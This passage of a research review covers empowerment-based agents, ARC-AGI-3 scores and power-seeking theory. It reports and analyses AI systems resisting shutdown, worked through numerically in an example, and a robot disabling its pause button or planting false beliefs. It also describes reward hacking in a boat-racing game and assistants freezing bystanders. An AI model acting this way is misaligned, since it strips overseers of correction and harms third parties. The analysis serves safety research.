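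To measure changes in behaviour, the researchers compared how much time the trained agents spent on each cell. Their score runs from 0, for identical patterns, to 2, for patterns with no overlap. The uncorrected agents scored between 0.27 and 0.99 against the agent with no bonus on the four maps compared. Half the score is the share of time spent in different places, which was about 14% to 50%. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, since the paper gives no score for two agents that both trained without a bonus. On several maps, the agents with a bonus came closer to the best route than the agent without one.

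The correction did not keep behaviour the same in practice. Its guarantee concerns the best strategy, though, which an agent may not reach in a short training run. The paper gives the length of training as 20.48, 10 and 2 million frames in different places. Its settings work out to about 2 million, compared with 40 million in the study it was modelled on. A bonus that a designer adds only to speed up learning can also change how the finished agent behaves.

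### Language models in games without instructions

Language models have made the argument for task rewards much stronger. Developers first train these models to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train them further on tasks with rewards. Pretraining gives a model information about what doors, keys and enemies tend to do, and about the need to try an unfamiliar button before relying on it. The model may need no separate reward for exploring, because it can infer that exploring is a way to win.

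The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) offers a good test. It has 135 sets of levels, each with its own rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Apart from easy opening levels, the designers aimed to exclude any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The score also penalises wasted moves, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level.

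When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best language model scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. With an adapter that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. In one of the adapter runs, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the newest scores are 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on the standard setup.

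Limited memory was a major reason the models had done poorly. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* reports the same problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories, although its motive for exploring had not changed.

These systems explore in a way that looks much like curiosity. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and revise it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent that tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected hypotheses. It scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard with "no learned exploration policy" and no training on the test games.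 Evidently, an agent can seek information efficiently in an unfamiliar world without being rewarded for it there.

The games do not show what such an agent would do without a task, however, because the standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" and the model can see which level it has reached. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the games as requiring the agent to discover what completes a level while letting it observe its progress across levels. That progress is a sparse task reward. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that players would set goals from their "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. By September, ARC Prize described the same ability as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", which fits the games better. The games are also deterministic, so they contain nothing like the noise screen. The scores cannot show whether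 the models' original training included a reward for curiosity.

Tasks can now be stated in general terms, which matters for Guckelsberger's argument. A reward for reaching food stops being useful when someone removes the food from the maze. Instructions such as "win" and "help the player" don't refer to food, doors or walls, and a model with enough background knowledge can work out what they require in each new game. Adaptivity is therefore no longer a reason to prefer intrinsic motivation in every case, though cost may still be one. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost about $475 per game, far too much for a minor character in a dungeon. A direct test would put a language model told to help the player into the same dungeon as the empowerment companion and change the rules for both.

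## Specifying objectives and the worry about power-seeking

Unlike an instruction such as "help the player", empowerment does not specify what a designer wants, so it carries over from one game to the next. The designer still makes choices that determine what the agent pursues. An agent that maximises its own options also has a reason to resist anyone who would take them away, including people who want to switch it off.

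### What the designer still chooses

Before computing coupled empowerment, a designer has to decide what each character senses, which actions it has, how far it looks ahead, how much weight each kind of empowerment gets, and what the agent assumes about the other character's behaviour.

The effect of sensor choice on behaviour is easy to overlook. In the 2016 companion study, Guckelsberger and colleagues let the companion sense its own position, direction and health but not the player's, so it ignored threats to the player when αP was zero. The player's sensor also reported whether the game was running, won or lost. The researchers wrote no reward for winning, but they did decide that winning and losing should count as different outcomes.

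The other choices mattered too. A minus sign on one weight, for example, was enough to turn help into hostility.

None of these choices refers to a particular map, so they stay useful for longer than a reward for reaching an exit. They are also harder to interpret. Anyone can tell what an agent rewarded for food will go after, but not what it will go after with a weight of 0.3 on transfer empowerment. Designers who use intrinsic motivation therefore still have to specify objectives, but at a more abstract level, where the consequences of each decision are harder to foresee.

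Guckelsberger and his co-authors acknowledged this drawback in 2016, writing that empowerment makes characters very adaptable but "might trigger surprising behaviour". This is a problem for game companies that need predictable products. They suggested that a company could fix the character's behaviour before release, use the formula only to give human designers ideas, or define illegal behaviours as constraints on top of the formula. Constraints would also reduce computation, because the character would have fewer actions to consider. They left such constraints out of their own study to see how rich the behaviour would be.

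However, constraints bring back some of the original difficulty. A rule against pushing the player into lava won't help if the next generated level has a pit instead.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that outside constraints also become less effective as agents get better at investigating the world for themselves. Designers would then have to shape the agent's built-in preferences. The group includes Daniel Polani, a co-inventor of empowerment. Their demonstration uses a small simulated maze in which the agent has three actions, so their conclusion about governing AI is an extrapolation.

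Task rewards also produce unwanted surprises, because agents find ways to score well without doing what the designer intended. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent its researchers had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. One such case is not enough to establish which approach is safer.

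### Power-seeking as a side effect and as an objective

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control and options because they help with almost any goal. Several AI researchers and philosophers had predicted that highly intelligent agents would behave this way, while others thought the prediction treated machines too much like people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, addressed the dispute mathematically. They defined an agent's power in a state s as the reward it could expect from there if it had a randomly chosen goal and acted perfectly:

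POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function, V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can earn under R starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can settle in either of two states, it can pick the better one, and its power rises to 2/3. One-step empowerment ranks the two situations in the same order, with 0 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

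The main theorem relies on swapping rewards between states. In an invented example, a robot can end up in any of three rooms or be permanently off, and these four states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will stay on, although none of these rewards was designed to make it survive. Turner and his co-authors proved that similar majorities exist in many environments where shutdown is one final state among many.

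The theorem covers only agents that act perfectly and can observe everything in a world with a finite number of states. "Most rewards" means most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, but designers do not choose among these at random. The move that leads to more power is also not always best, and in one of the paper's examples with random rewards, it is best only a third of the time. Turner and his co-authors state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they do not yet know when power-seeking agents would disempower others. On this point they cite Guckelsberger's game studies as evidence that reducing a person's empowerment produces hostile behaviour and increasing it produces helpful behaviour.

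Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that agents act perfectly and extended the result to a wide range of decision-making procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

Most agents keep their options open as a side effect of pursuing something else, but for an agent that maximises its own empowerment, keeping options open is the objective. Such an agent is power-seeking by design, even if its designers don't think of it in those terms. This is why Guckelsberger and Salge remark that it would resist being shut down.

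The two measures differ, however. Empowerment depends only on where an agent could be at the end of its lookahead, not on what it could do on the way. For example, suppose a customer in each of two cafés chooses one of two drinks and later sits in one of two seats. In the first café the drink determines the seat, and in the second the customer chooses both freely. If the final sensor reading shows only the seat, empowerment is one bit in both cafés, although the customer has more control in the second. Turner and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to argue for their own measure, but accept that an adjusted version of empowerment could handle it.

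How dangerous the tendency is also depends on what the agent can sense and do, and on how far ahead it looks. An agent that looks two steps ahead in an empty room moves away from the walls. For an agent with a bank account, an internet connection and a long lookahead, the same formula would favour collecting money and computing power.

### Whether the agent accepts being switched off

An invented example shows how the weights affect shutdown. An agent on open floor with a lookahead of two has 3.70 bits of empowerment, and switching it off would reduce this to zero. The agent uses the companion's weights, 0.2 for its own empowerment and 0.5 for the person's. The example leaves out transfer empowerment.

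weighted loss to the agent = 0.2 × 3.70 = 0.74

gain the person must receive = 0.74 / 0.5 = 1.48 bits

The agent accepts shutdown only if being shut down raises the person's empowerment by more than 1.48 bits. In a predictable world, that means nearly tripling the number of outcomes the person can bring about. If the person would gain only one bit, which would double the number of outcomes, the agent resists.

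The threshold rises with the agent's own abilities. An agent with 10 bits of empowerment and the same weights would require a gain of more than 4 bits, or more than 16 times as many outcomes. Transfer empowerment would raise the threshold further, since an agent that is switched off cannot influence what the person perceives.

If the weight on the agent's own empowerment is zero, any gain for the person is enough. Ranking the person's empowerment above the agent's, as Guckelsberger and his co-authors suggested for games, would have the same effect. Either change also removes the motive that led the 2018 adversary to heal a player it had trapped. But neither guarantees that the agent will accept shutdown, because shutdown may reduce the person's empowerment.

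### Making people's empowerment the target

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani had proposed motivating robots to preserve people's options. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani matched each law to a kind of empowerment: protection to the human's empowerment, obedience to the influence that the human's actions could have on the robot, and self-preservation to the robot's own empowerment.

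One of their reasons was that robots could not understand words such as "harm". This reason is weaker now that language models can follow instructions in ordinary language. Their other point still applies, since even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. They also objected to relying on a kill switch, because stopping a robot in the middle of a vital job can hurt someone.

Salge and Polani offered simulations as a proof of principle and did not claim that their measures fully account for ethical behaviour. A weighted sum would also lack the strict order of Asimov's laws, so a large loss for the robot could outweigh a smaller gain for a person, as the shutdown example shows.

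Later researchers concentrated on the human's empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant to increase the influence that a person's actions actually have, instead of the largest influence they could have. The assistant learns two predictions of the future, and only one of them takes the person's latest action into account. Its reward is the difference:

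reward = log P(future | situation, assistant's action, person's action) − log P(future | situation, assistant's action)

The reward is high, on average, when knowing what the person did makes the future much easier to predict. The assistant can therefore help without working out what the person wants.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human's part. In the cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.33 when the assistant used the method, compared with 69.26 when it acted at random and 39.24 when it tried to infer the human's reward. The method also scored highest in the other two kitchens.

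Myers and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals often close off other options. The researchers give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. The researchers also warn that changing one sign turns the method into a tool for disempowering political opponents, the same change that produced Guckelsberger's adversary.

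*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants based on language models. The researchers fine-tuned them on about 4,100 examples from programming-contest submissions, with another language model playing the human programmer. Their method led to more correct solutions on the first attempt than any of the alternatives they tested.

### Measuring power by goals

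Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, think that empowerment measures the wrong thing, because influence over the world is not the same as being able to get what one wants. They start from a wide set of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person will reach it, reduced if this would take a long time. The person's power is then:

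power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, they can reach each of four outcomes half the time, which gives 0 bits. The measure therefore favours reliable options.

The new measure also allows for human error. If someone is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one, they have the most power with about ten options, because more options lead to too many mistakes. A robot maximising ordinary empowerment would keep adding options. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and values the future highly, a robot maximising the new measure asks for confirmation once before carrying out an order.

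Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining several people's power gives extra protection to those with the least. At its basic setting, if two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit.

This robot gives no weight to its own options, but it can still resist shutdown. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if it thinks its help is very valuable or that people will use the button too often. A robot that overestimated its usefulness could therefore stop people from correcting it. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could lead to such "wishful thinking".

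They also foresee that the robot might do research that only it can understand and so become more powerful than the people it is helping. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. The designer also has to set seven parameters, such as how strongly to protect the least powerful, and specify the range of possible goals and a model of how people behave. This again moves the specification problem, this time into assumptions about people.

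The analysis is theoretical, but Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small grid. The robot did not know the goal of a simulated person, who was separated from it by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This result shows that help can emerge without a task reward, but the experiment did not test the buttons or the protection of several people.

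### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person can take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts of a five-by-five grid, each containing an assistant, the user it served and a bystander. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment, measured over three steps, than an assistant that acted at random.

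| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: empowerment assistant | Bystander loses: goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost. Sometimes the assistant caused harm by failing to act. In one layout, it left the bystander trapped behind a box in a corner because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

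Empowerment does better in the last row. An assistant that knew the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander, who might get in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random. Its better record may therefore come from that assumption rather than from regard for the bystander.

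The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. Someone still has to decide how much each person's options count. The assistant also has to know who is affected and what they can do, which is easy in a 25-cell grid but would be harder in a city.

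### Guckelsberger's stated aims

In public descriptions of his work, Guckelsberger presents self-directed AI mainly as a source of creativity and help. His project on new models of intrinsic motivation, which ran from 2022 to 2025, aimed partly at household robots that can assist with tasks nobody programmed them for, according to Research.fi's *NEXT-IM*. His research group's page, Aalto University's *Autotelic Interaction Research*, lists "insights into human-AI goal alignment" among its contributions, as a way to make interaction richer and more meaningful. This interest in alignment is broader than preventing AI from seeking power, which neither description discusses.

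His current project (September 2025 to August 2029) concerns creative AI that has its own motivation and does not learn from examples of human creativity. Aalto University's *Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence* presents this as an alternative to systems that imitate people and may flatten human expression. Without human examples, such a system would depend more on the motivation its designers choose. The project will use art to explore the "utopias and dystopias" this could lead to, and exhibitions will give the public a say in how the technology develops.
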